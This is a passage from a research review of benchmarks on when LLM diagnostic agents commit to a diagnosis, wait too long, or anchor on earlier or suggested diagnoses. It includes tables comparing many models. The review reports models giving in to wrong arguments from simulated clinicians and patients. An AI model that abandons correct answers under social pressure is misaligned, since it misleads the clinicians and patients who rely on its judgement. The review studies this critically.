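### Submitting before the boundary

In the loop that Feng and colleagues built, the first submission ends the case, so there are no second thoughts. Their sufficiency boundary also has a formal definition. Let C(t) be the set of listed diagnoses that are logically compatible with the first t observations, and let d* be the correct diagnosis. The boundary is then

t* = min { t : C(t) = {d*} }

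Across the 1,050 cases, the boundary comes on average at observation 21.3 out of 25.6, so an agent must see about five-sixths of a case before it may answer. In one case, surgeons operating on a 56-year-old man with gradual hearing loss in his right ear find a muddy, clay-like substance behind the eardrum at observation 7. The boundary comes at observation 9, when a tissue sample shows branching fungal threads. An agent that submitted "fungus ball" at observation 7 would be correct but would have answered before the boundary.

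Feng and colleagues tested nine open-weight models. They ran seven of them again in reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The figures in the table are percentages of cases.

| Model | Early | At or after the boundary | Never answered | Early, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 99.7 |
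| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 46.6 | 18.1 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 45.1 | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 49.1 | 9.9 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 54.5 | 8.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | 50.5 | 33.7 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0 | 52.2 | 30.9 | not tested |

The reliability of these figures depends on the boundary, which language models placed. Feng and colleagues had another model check each boundary, and then five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 of the cases. The researchers accepted 94.0%, and their own placements typically differed by less than one observation. However, only 1,810 of 7,472 usable questions passed the filtering, and requiring three models to agree on the exact observation probably favours cases with one decisive finding, which many real patients never have.

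The instructions were also a little looser than the standard. They told the agent to answer once it could exclude the alternatives "with adequate confidence", and an agent might reasonably think it had reached that point before exclusion was logically complete. If submissions up to two observations early count as on time, Qwen3.8-27B's early rate drops from 36.6% to 21.0%, and Kimi-K2.6's from 17.0% to 10.7%, so a good part of the better models' early submissions were only one or two observations early. Qwen3-8B's rate hardly changes, falling to 96.0%.

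But strict scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the early diagnoses were mostly wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 10.4% for Qwen3-8B to 47.1% for Qwen3.8-27B. Agents that had seen enough evidence, and were marked as early only because the rule was strict, would have done far better. The cases are published case reports, which do not reflect how often diseases occur in ordinary practice, so guessing from a few early findings may succeed less often here than on a ward.

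The most surprising results came from reasoning mode, in which all seven models submitted early in at least 94% of cases and six became less accurate. Qwen3.8-27B's submitted diagnoses were right 72.9% of the time without reasoning and 36.8% with it. The Qwen models were also overconfident in this mode, with their top diagnosis leading the runner-up by more than 99 percentage points on average. Reasoning about a handful of findings may lead a model to a conclusion that it then acts on, but Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also tried reasoning mode only on open-weight models that received one observation at a time. The finding would be alarming if it held for the strongest proprietary models, but it is too early to assume that it does.

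A lack of medical knowledge does not explain most of the early errors. Feng and colleagues read the probabilities each model assigned to the ten answer labels. Among runs still going at the boundary, the probability assigned to the correct diagnosis averaged between 0.70 and 0.86. Those runs might have been the easier ones, so the team also took the cases that had ended early with a wrong answer and showed the models the evidence up to the boundary in a fresh conversation. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49–78% of these cases.

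### Blocking early submissions

The most direct way to test whether stopping early causes errors is to prevent models from stopping early. Feng and colleagues reran every case in which a model had submitted early, whether its answer was right or wrong, and added a gate. Whenever the model tried to submit before the boundary, the gate turned the submission into a wait and the model received the next observation. Once it reached the boundary, the model could answer or keep waiting.

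With the gate, accuracy on the cases submitted early rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, had submitted early in 371 cases and got 32.6% of them right. With the gate, it got 62.3% right. The extra evidence did a little harm, as 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases went from a right answer to a wrong one or to no answer.

This is stronger evidence than any count of errors, because the same model worked through the same case with only its stopping point changed.

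The gains apply only to cases with an early submission, so models that rarely submitted early improved little overall. Across all 1,050 cases, Qwen3-8B improved by 44.9 points, but each of the Kimi models improved by only 5.3. The gate also opened at a boundary that annotators had placed with knowledge of the whole case, which no hospital system has for a new patient. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on what better timing could achieve, but does not show how an agent would find the right time by itself.

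The gate improved the models' timing, but they still gave a wrong diagnosis or none at all in 17% to 44% of the cases.

The gate also deleted each blocked diagnosis from the model's conversation history. An agent whose earlier answers stayed in its history might stick to them, and would then benefit less from the same delay.

### Reordered and misleading evidence

An agent's decision to submit should depend on what the evidence shows, but in practice it also depends on a good deal else. Feng and colleagues' shuffling test changed some outcomes by changing when the agents stopped. Even when an agent reached the boundary in both orders, its final outcome still differed, usually in 6–21% of cases.

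Some of this is instability. Feng and colleagues also kept the evidence the same and reassigned the letters A to J among the diagnoses, which changed 9.7–28.8% of outcomes. In another test, they compared repeating an earlier finding with adding a clinically irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Neither added clinical information, but the agent's next response differed between the two in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons. Any effect of evidence order has to be judged against this instability.

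Misleading evidence had a more systematic effect. For each of 318 cases, Feng and colleagues wrote a weak and a strong version of an extra finding that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. When the finding came early in the case, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. A sound reasoner would also be swayed by such a finding, so this effect is not by itself a fault. Norman raised the same objection to the student experiment.

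Errors caused by misleading findings added after the boundary are harder to excuse, because by then the evidence has ruled out every listed alternative. In one case, a woman with infertility has an X-ray of her womb and fallopian tubes, and the contrast dye appears in her bowel, which reveals an abnormal passage between a tube and the gut. The added finding is an inflamed cervix, which she may well have too, but it doesn't explain the dye. Across the 318 cases, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, by 3.9–17.9 points, when the misleading finding inserted after the boundary was strong than when it was weak. An agent that waits for sufficient evidence can therefore still go wrong if it weighs a later finding badly.

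### Waiting too long

An agent can avoid early submissions by never answering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Feng and colleagues tested alongside a control system they had built, submitted early in only 11.3% of cases, but in 59.8% it reached the end of the evidence without giving a diagnosis. When it did answer, it was right about 85% of the time. With unanswered cases counted as failures, its accuracy was 34.2%, the lowest of the five models compared.

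By the end of each case, the evidence supported a single answer and the instructions were to give one, so withholding a diagnosis wasn't a considered refusal to guess. On a ward, an agent like this would do less direct harm than one that guesses, but the clinician would still have an undiagnosed patient after every result was in, and waiting would not have helped.

The failure to answer seems to have come largely from the format of the conversation. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no answer in 56.0% when it could see its whole record of earlier actions, which was mostly "wait". When Feng and colleagues showed it only its last two actions, while keeping all the patient's evidence in view, the figure fell to 36.0%, possibly because the model was inclined to repeat "wait" after writing it many times. Changing the response format and the way the software tracked the case brought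 the figure down to 12.5%, and accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0%.

The fix also made Claude Opus 4.8 submit early more often, in 28.5% of cases in the final set-up, well over twice its rate in the main comparison. The trade-off was still worthwhile under the benchmark's scoring, but it might not be for a hospital that fears wrong diagnoses more than missing ones.

Other models' results also changed with the set-up. Kimi-K2.6 submitted early in 17.0% of cases in the first experiment and in 49.6% when it served as a baseline for the control system, while its share of unanswered cases fell from 30.9% to 5.3%. The early-submission rate therefore depends on the prompt and software as well as the model, and it would be unwise to assume the same rate for another product that uses the same model.

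Over-waiting also occurs outside this benchmark. In the question-first version of MINT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no final answer in 21.7% of the MedQA cases, and MedGemma-27B, a medical model, gave none in 50.3%. When Fang and colleagues held the question back until the end, these figures fell to 2.0% and 0.3%. Both models could answer the questions, but when invited to wait, they sometimes kept waiting even after receiving the last piece of evidence.

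### When the agent chooses the tests

In all these experiments, the agent received the evidence without having to ask for it. An agent that has to ask can also stop too soon by never requesting the finding that would have changed its diagnosis.

Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, modelled their test on the oral examinations that medical students sit. The agent questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders laboratory tests and scans, and then gives a final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, ranked the right diagnosis first in 17% of cases in its provisional answer and 35% in its final answer. When it received the whole case at once, it did so in 69%. The other five models showed similar gaps. DeepSeek-R1 went through an average of only two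 rounds of questions and one or two rounds of tests, and scored 23% at the end of the examination, compared with 61% when given full information.

Chiu and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 291 to premature closure, 348 to poor choice of hypotheses, 90 to inadequate investigation and 9 to coding errors. By that count, premature closure caused about two in five failures. This figure deserves little weight because the sorting covered only failures, as in the 2005 review of internists' errors. The categories also overlap, since an agent with a poor list of hypotheses will usually stop early as well. The gap between the interactive and full-information scores is better evidence, but it doesn't separate stopping too soon from asking for the wrong things.

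The chest-pain benchmark of Wu and colleagues, which uses real patient records, partly separates these faults. Each of the ten models answered once from the triage information alone and once from the complete record, which gives a floor and a ceiling for its score as an agent. Most of the agents achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of the possible gain. In 45% of the cases that an agent failed, the same model also failed with the complete record, so more tests would probably not have helped. In the other 55%, the model succeeded with the complete record, so the agent may well have failed because of evidence it hadn't collected.

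The agents that missed heart attacks, for example, had typically looked at about one troponin result when three were available. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and doctors measure it repeatedly because a rising level is more informative than a single value. Wu and colleagues describe a general habit of letting one test value decide the diagnosis.

However, the model with the shortest workups also had the highest average score, though it was right in only about half the cases. Qwen3.8-27B took a median of four steps and spent $105 per patient, less than a third of what any other model spent when all ten worked from text alone. But it missed 30.2% of the time-critical diagnoses, such as heart attack and pulmonary embolism. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took six steps, spent $374 and scored slightly lower on average, but missed 24.5%. An agent that stops early can therefore do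 well on most patients and still miss the diagnoses where a mistake is most dangerous, and its average score will not show this.

Some agents failed in the opposite way. Hulu-Med-30A3, one of the medical models, sometimes kept ordering tests until it reached the 20-step limit. In those cases, two-thirds of its steps were repeat orders for tests that the hospital had never done, most often CT angiography, even though the system had already reported that no result existed. These repeat orders added no evidence, so a long workup doesn't by itself show that an agent was careful.

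### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, is the newest proprietary model in these experiments on timing. Two later benchmarks test newer models, but neither directly measures early submission.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) separately scores whether the model reached the right diagnosis, asked the essential questions, and completed the required clinical actions. The table includes GPT-4o, an older model, for comparison.

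| Model | Correct diagnosis | Essential questions asked | Clinical actions completed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 73.5% | 53.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 3.9% |

The newest models were right about nine times in ten, but fully met the standard in fewer than a third of cases. Much of this gap looks like the lucky or well-informed guessing that Feng and colleagues wanted to penalise, where the diagnosis is correct but the workup is incomplete. This is weaker evidence of premature closure than a diagnosis submitted before a marked boundary, because a required action can be good practice without helping to identify the right diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed more accurately than GPT-5.4 and asked more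 of the essential questions, but completed the required actions less often.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, tested the decision to stop more directly. They reconstructed 40 patients' hospital histories from real records and picked 240 decision points. At each point, each model was given everything known by then and had to choose, among other things, whether to investigate, treat, wait or stop. Kimi K3 made the right choice most often, at 72.1%, followed by Qwen3.7-Max at 71.8% and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 70.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 54.0%. These scores do not distinguish stopping too soon from carrying on too long.

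The models were much better at identifying relevant evidence than at acting on it. Their median scores, on a scale that combines completeness and precision, were 48% for identifying evidence and 12% for choosing the next actions. The 12% partly reflects strict marking, since three physicians who did a subset of the same tasks scored 19 points higher than the models on next actions, which would put them at only about 30%. But the gap between identifying evidence and acting on it resembles what Feng and colleagues found at the sufficiency boundary, where models often gave the correct diagnosis a high probability and kept waiting.

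## Do agents hold on to a first or suggested diagnosis?

An agent that has all the evidence it needs can still go wrong by giving too much weight to a diagnosis it reached a few steps earlier, or to one that a clinician or patient suggested. The agent's own earlier diagnosis adds nothing to the findings behind it, so it should carry no extra weight when new findings arrive. But a clinician's opinion may rest on something the agent hasn't seen, so ignoring it could be a bigger mistake than giving it too much weight.

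### The agent's own first diagnosis

Braitsch and colleagues tracked how the diagnoses of 32 models changed over time in OncoRounds, their benchmark of 20 difficult, invented blood-cancer cases. The models were all released by February 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each case has three rounds: a clinic visit, the first week on the ward, and the full laboratory characterisation of the disease. In every round the model requests information and then commits to a diagnosis. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini compared each diagnosis with a specialist's reference answer and marked it right, partly right or wrong.

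| First-round diagnosis | Attempts | Fully right in the last round | Not fully right in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 307 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Wrong or partly right | 323 | 34.4% | 65.6% |

Braitsch and colleagues see pronounced anchoring here and write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones. But their figures are 65.6% and 49.2%, so wrong diagnoses persisted only a third more often. A more useful comparison is how often the final diagnosis was right after a right first diagnosis and after a wrong one. If the first diagnosis had no connection with the last, both figures would be about 42%. They are 15 percentage points apart, but some of that gap probably reflects the model's ability and the case's difficulty, since a strong model on an easy case will tend to be right both times without holding on to its first diagnosis.

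The marking standard also rose between rounds. In one case, the right answer in the first round was myelodysplastic syndrome, which 29 models gave. By the third round, the reference answer was relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, with its subtype, chromosome abnormalities and risk group. Of those 29 models, 26 count as having deteriorated. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM 5 did not anchor on their first diagnosis. They correctly changed it to the leukaemia when the evidence changed, and lost marks for details such as the risk group.

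Across all cases, entirely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the third, while partly right ones rose from 34.3% to 46.8%. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that most of the deterioration was a failure to refine the diagnosis, and suggest that the models anchored on an early level of detail. This stretches the meaning of "anchoring", because a doctor who correctly says "leukaemia" but can't name the subtype may not know the classification, or may not have seen the test result that identifies it.

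Part of the apparent anchoring was due to the models stopping their requests too soon, so they often hadn't seen the results they seemed to underweight. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results became available.

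The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its first-round misses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of nine. GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode lost two of its 11 correct diagnoses, and Qwen3 Next 80B lost five of six. These counts are small, so each model's rates are rough.

Braitsch and colleagues also looked for anchoring in the written reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full. In one example, a 70-year-old man had a lump on his ankle and was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed he had HIV and kept Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, as its diagnosis throughout the first round. The man was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs to prevent infection after a transplant for lymphoma, which had come back.

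Such examples were rare. Claude Opus 4.6, which did the marking, found reasoning errors of any kind, including invented facts, contradictions and biases, in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The rate ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Either most of the persistent errors had other causes, or the written reasoning didn't reveal what drove the answers. The second explanation is plausible because 91% of the evaluations met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, yet the 32 models averaged only 56% overall accuracy.

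*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. It ran each consultation twice, opening once with findings from each condition. GPT-5.6 asked the questions and could name any number of diagnoses. It found the condition presented first about twice as often as the other one, and most often named only that condition. Because the patients were the same in both runs and only the opening changed, this is much better evidence than OncoRounds that the start of a case influences the agent's diagnosis.

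However, both diagnoses were right, so GPT-5.6's behaviour is closer to search satisficing (ending the search after finding one answer) than to keeping a wrong diagnosis. In a related test, Kesmen and colleagues followed the first complaint with two symptoms common to both conditions instead of two that belonged to the first alone. This raised detection of the second condition from 37% to 51%. Making GPT-5.6 continue for 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. The opening complaint was only part of the problem, because GPT-5.6 did poorly even with the full record. In one of the benchmark's two collections of cases, it named exactly the right pair of conditions for 10% of patients with two conditions when it had the full record, and for 6% when it had to ask questions.

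An agent can also hold on to its first diagnosis by asking the wrong questions. *MTDiag* (2026) maps each question to the disease it would help to identify. In one example dialogue, the examiner suspects migraine, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and misses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. *MTDiag* calls this anchoring, but under Martínez and Martínez's distinction it is confirmation bias, because the error is in the choice of questions.

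Some models readily abandon a wrong answer when later evidence arrives, as GPT-5-mini did in Fang and colleagues' MINT benchmark.

### Familiar patterns and unfamiliar voices

An agent may also favour a diagnosis because the case resembles a common pattern. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested this with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a typical case and a copy with a few key findings replaced, so that a similar disease becomes the right answer. The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed typical cases for which the model repeated its diagnosis on the altered copy, where it was wrong.

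The rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all 15 models tested on their own, it ranged from 37% to 66%. In more than 35% of the GPT-5 errors examined, the model's reasoning ignored the key findings completely.

The model sees the two cases separately and has no earlier answer to hold on to, so this serious weakness isn't anchoring in the usual sense. The cases were also unusually hard. Chen and colleagues chose ones in which the right diagnosis and the closest alternative had almost equal probabilities, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the typical versions correctly. Three models checked whether each altered case supported its new diagnosis, and at least two had to agree that it did. They were told the intended answer, so they might have just accepted it. Four physicians provided a better check when they reviewed 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1%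 met the standard.

Chen and colleagues also built an agent that lists the candidate diagnoses, looks up the findings that separate them, and penalises any candidate whose expected findings are missing. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, this lowered the trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%. Adding a memory of solved training cases lowered it to 33.8%. The full system also raised accuracy on the typical cases from 40% to 69%, but its training cases came from the same collection as the test cases, so the improvement may be smaller on cases from other sources.

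The way a patient tells the story can change a model's answer. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice, a voice of financial strain that focused on money and work, and a cultural voice that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve fairly small open-weight models (3 to 24 billion parameters) averaged 63.5% accuracy with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the financial voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice.

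One case, about a patient with a form of frontotemporal dementia, has two versions. In the cultural version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The clinical version says that the patient has no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models gave the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations, from the cultural version. The mention of spirits seems to have suggested hallucinations even though the patient denied having them.

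Singh and colleagues call this narrative anchoring, but nobody proposed a diagnosis to the models, so it is sensitivity to wording. The patients' accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually contained extra details, and the model that wrote them was set to produce more random output. The penalty was similar for shorter and longer accounts. It was 6.8 points in 84 cases where the account of financial strain happened to include the whole original text, so missing facts can't be the full explanation.

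Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner removed only 14% of the gap, and adding step-by-step reasoning brought this to 22%. The gap halved when each model rewrote the account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary, and accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. But 34% of those summaries stated an age that the patient hadn't given, so a clinician would still need to see the original account.

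### When an agent should give way

An agent is sometimes right to change its diagnosis when someone disagrees. In the embolism example, suppose the agent has seen the swollen calf and puts embolism at 40%. A clinician who has examined the patient says it looks like embolism. Suppose clinicians in this position say so for 60% of patients with an embolism and 15% of those with heart failure (these figures are invented too). The opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds of embolism from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73%. The agent should make embolism its leading diagnosis, even if the clinician gives no reason.

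This calculation assumes that the clinician's opinion rests on more than the calf. If the clinician has only read the same notes, the opinion mostly repeats evidence the agent has already counted, and its ratio falls towards 1. It still deserves some weight if the clinician reads the notes better than the agent does. Repeating an opinion adds no evidence, whether it comes from a clinician or a patient. But the first time a patient says "It's my heart again", the agent may learn of an earlier diagnosis, which is evidence.

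An agent therefore needs some idea of how reliable the other person is, because always deferring to them works well with an excellent specialist but badly with a confused beginner.

### Suggestions from clinicians

Researchers noticed early on that suggestive wording could mislead medical models. According to Braitsch and colleagues, Schmidgall and colleagues used their BiasMedQA benchmark in 2024 to show that cognitive biases lowered diagnostic accuracy, and that some model families were less affected than others.

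*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It used eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each answered every case 20 times from the case alone, 20 times with an expert's notes attached and 20 times with misleading notes.

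The expert's notes listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. For the misleading notes, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The expert's notes raised the share of answers that listed the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 points, and the misleading notes lowered it by an average of 5.4. The gain is hard to interpret because a model could achieve it by copying the expert's list. The loss varied widely among models: GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, and GPT-5 without reasoning fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. GPT-5 lost 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's results hardly changed. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis but never argued for a particular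 wrong one, which makes them a fairly mild form of bad advice.

Lopez and colleagues then took answers that listed the right diagnosis and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. The simulated clinician argued against its choice, for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The first two columns of figures in the table give their results. The last three, calculated from those results, show how often a disagreement would end with the right diagnosis if the clinician were right in 20%, 50% or 80% of disagreements and the model were right in the rest.

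| Model | Accepted a right correction | Gave in to a wrong argument | Ends right: clinician right 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 22% | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 61% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly everything the clinician argued, so its diagnosis after an argument is only as good as the clinician's. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely changed its diagnosis, which protects it from a poor clinician but also stops it benefiting from a good one. GPT-5 without reasoning did best of the three when the model and the clinician were equally likely to be right, although it accepted almost half of the wrong arguments. Reasoning therefore made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis without making it better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If anchoring includes holding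 on to one's own diagnosis, agents should aim to accept good suggestions as well as resist bad ones.

In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than an implausible one. Supporting reasons had mixed effects. They made GPT-5 without reasoning more likely to abandon a right diagnosis (45.7%, against 16.5% for a bare assertion), but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to do so (42.9%, against 73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative.

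Bad advice about what to do next can be more dangerous than a bad list of diagnoses. Physicians graded how much harm each misleading next step could cause. Of the steps they judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut the average share repeated across all configurations from 32.1% to 5.3%, while retaining 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. This requires running the model many times for each case, but the extra cost is reasonable when a bad step might be fatal.

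As a simpler remedy, Lopez and colleagues began the clinician's notes with a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. They tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three recovered the right diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading notes, and still benefited from the expert's notes. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash became little or no better at ranking the right diagnosis first, and none of the prompts reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps.

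### Suggestions from patients

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis in mind. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated such patients using 1,273 exam questions. GPT-4o-mini played two versions of each patient. The neutral patient described the case fully. The biased patient believed one of the wrong answer options, stressed whatever seemed to support it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose among four options.

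The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the transcript and made the final choice.

| Model that interviewed the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Neutral, o1-mini decides | Biased, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |
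| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |

The biased patient lowered every model's score by between 7 and 39 points, and between 47% and 81% of the resulting errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected by chance, but they gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which would probably account for more than a third of errors anyway. A fairer comparison would be how often the models chose that option with a neutral patient. All six models are old and the simulated patient was unusually stubborn, so the results show how badly a consultation can go, which may not be typical.

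Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects helped most consistently, recovering 2.5 to 5.5 points. Asking it to look for bias in what the patient said had mixed results, and asking it to separate objective facts from opinions made four of the six models worse.

Letting o1-mini make the diagnosis helped much more, but largely because o1-mini was the better diagnostician, as its results with neutral patients show. Its accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with biased patients, compared with only 2.1 points lower when it also conducted the interview. Some of the harm done in the first model's conversation may therefore carry over to a new model that reads the transcript. GPT-4o was already fairly resistant to biased patients, and the handover slightly lowered accuracy with them.

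Newer open-weight models also change their diagnoses when patients object. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested six, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B, with simulated patients who pushed back for three turns without giving any new clinical information. In five of the models, at least 70% of the changes in the leading diagnosis came after the first objection; in Gemma-3-27B, 54.1% did. These percentages don't measure how often the diagnosis changed, but *The Patient Is Always Right?* concludes that a single objection was usually enough to change it. Such changes are hard to justify, since the objection contained no new findings.

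Real patients often build their belief into the question instead of arguing for it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from an online medical forum, each containing a false assumption that the replying clinician had corrected. In a typical example, someone finds a small bump under an arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three open-weight models often gave advice that relied on the false assumption, sometimes after pointing out that it was false.

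### What a test of anchoring must control

An experimenter can test whether an agent anchors on its own diagnosis by giving two copies of the same model the same findings, but deleting the earlier diagnosis from one copy's history. If the copy that kept the diagnosis gives it more often over many runs, the earlier answer is the cause. OncoRounds can't show whether this happens because the earlier diagnoses stayed in the conversation throughout. Reordering the findings is a weaker test because, when Feng and colleagues tried it, much of the effect came from changing when the agents stopped.

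Both copies must receive the later evidence, and the standard for a correct answer must stay the same throughout. Otherwise, a missed test or a stricter answer key can look like anchoring.

A test of how agents respond to a suggested diagnosis needs three versions of each case: one with the right suggestion, one with a wrong suggestion, and one with none. If every suggestion is wrong, the model that changes its answer least will always look best. The test also needs a neutral challenge, such as "please reconsider", because some models may change their answer whenever they are asked to look again.

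The experimenter should also vary the source's reliability and tell the agent how reliable it is. For example, the same suggestion could come from a specialist who is right nine times in ten or from a student who is right three times in ten. A sound agent would accept the suggestion more often from the specialist. An agent that accepts it equally often from both is either deferring to whoever speaks or ignoring both.

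## Do agents and clinicians fail in the same way?

Clinicians and language models both commit early and follow misleading findings, but most experiments tested only one group, with its own cases and rules. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models and three clinicians the same unfolding conversations. The task was triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Like diagnosis, triage calls for a judgement that should change as findings arrive.

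### The same conversations for both groups

The study used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in US emergency departments. Patients who need immediate life-saving treatment are level 1, and those who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Patients expected to need none are level 5, those expected to need one are level 4, and those expected to need two or more are level 3, unless dangerous vital signs raise them to level 2.

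Privacy rules prevent access to real triage conversations, so Srirag and colleagues used language models to generate 425 nurse–patient conversations from hospital records. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The models assigned a triage level at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which cover the patient's main reason for coming. The others came after a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns, so a 20-turn conversation has checkpoints at turns 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

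The measure of agreement with the reference level was quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of patients with reference level i and assigned level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of levels were unrelated. Squaring the difference between levels makes an error of four levels count 16 times as much as an error of one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. A model that assigned every patient to level 3 would score 0, even though it would never be wrong by more than two levels.

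The table shows each model's agreement on the simulated cases, with reasoning mode off. For the last column, the models read the whole conversation except the first four turns.

| Model | Full hospital record | Opening four turns | Whole conversation | Without the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
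| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

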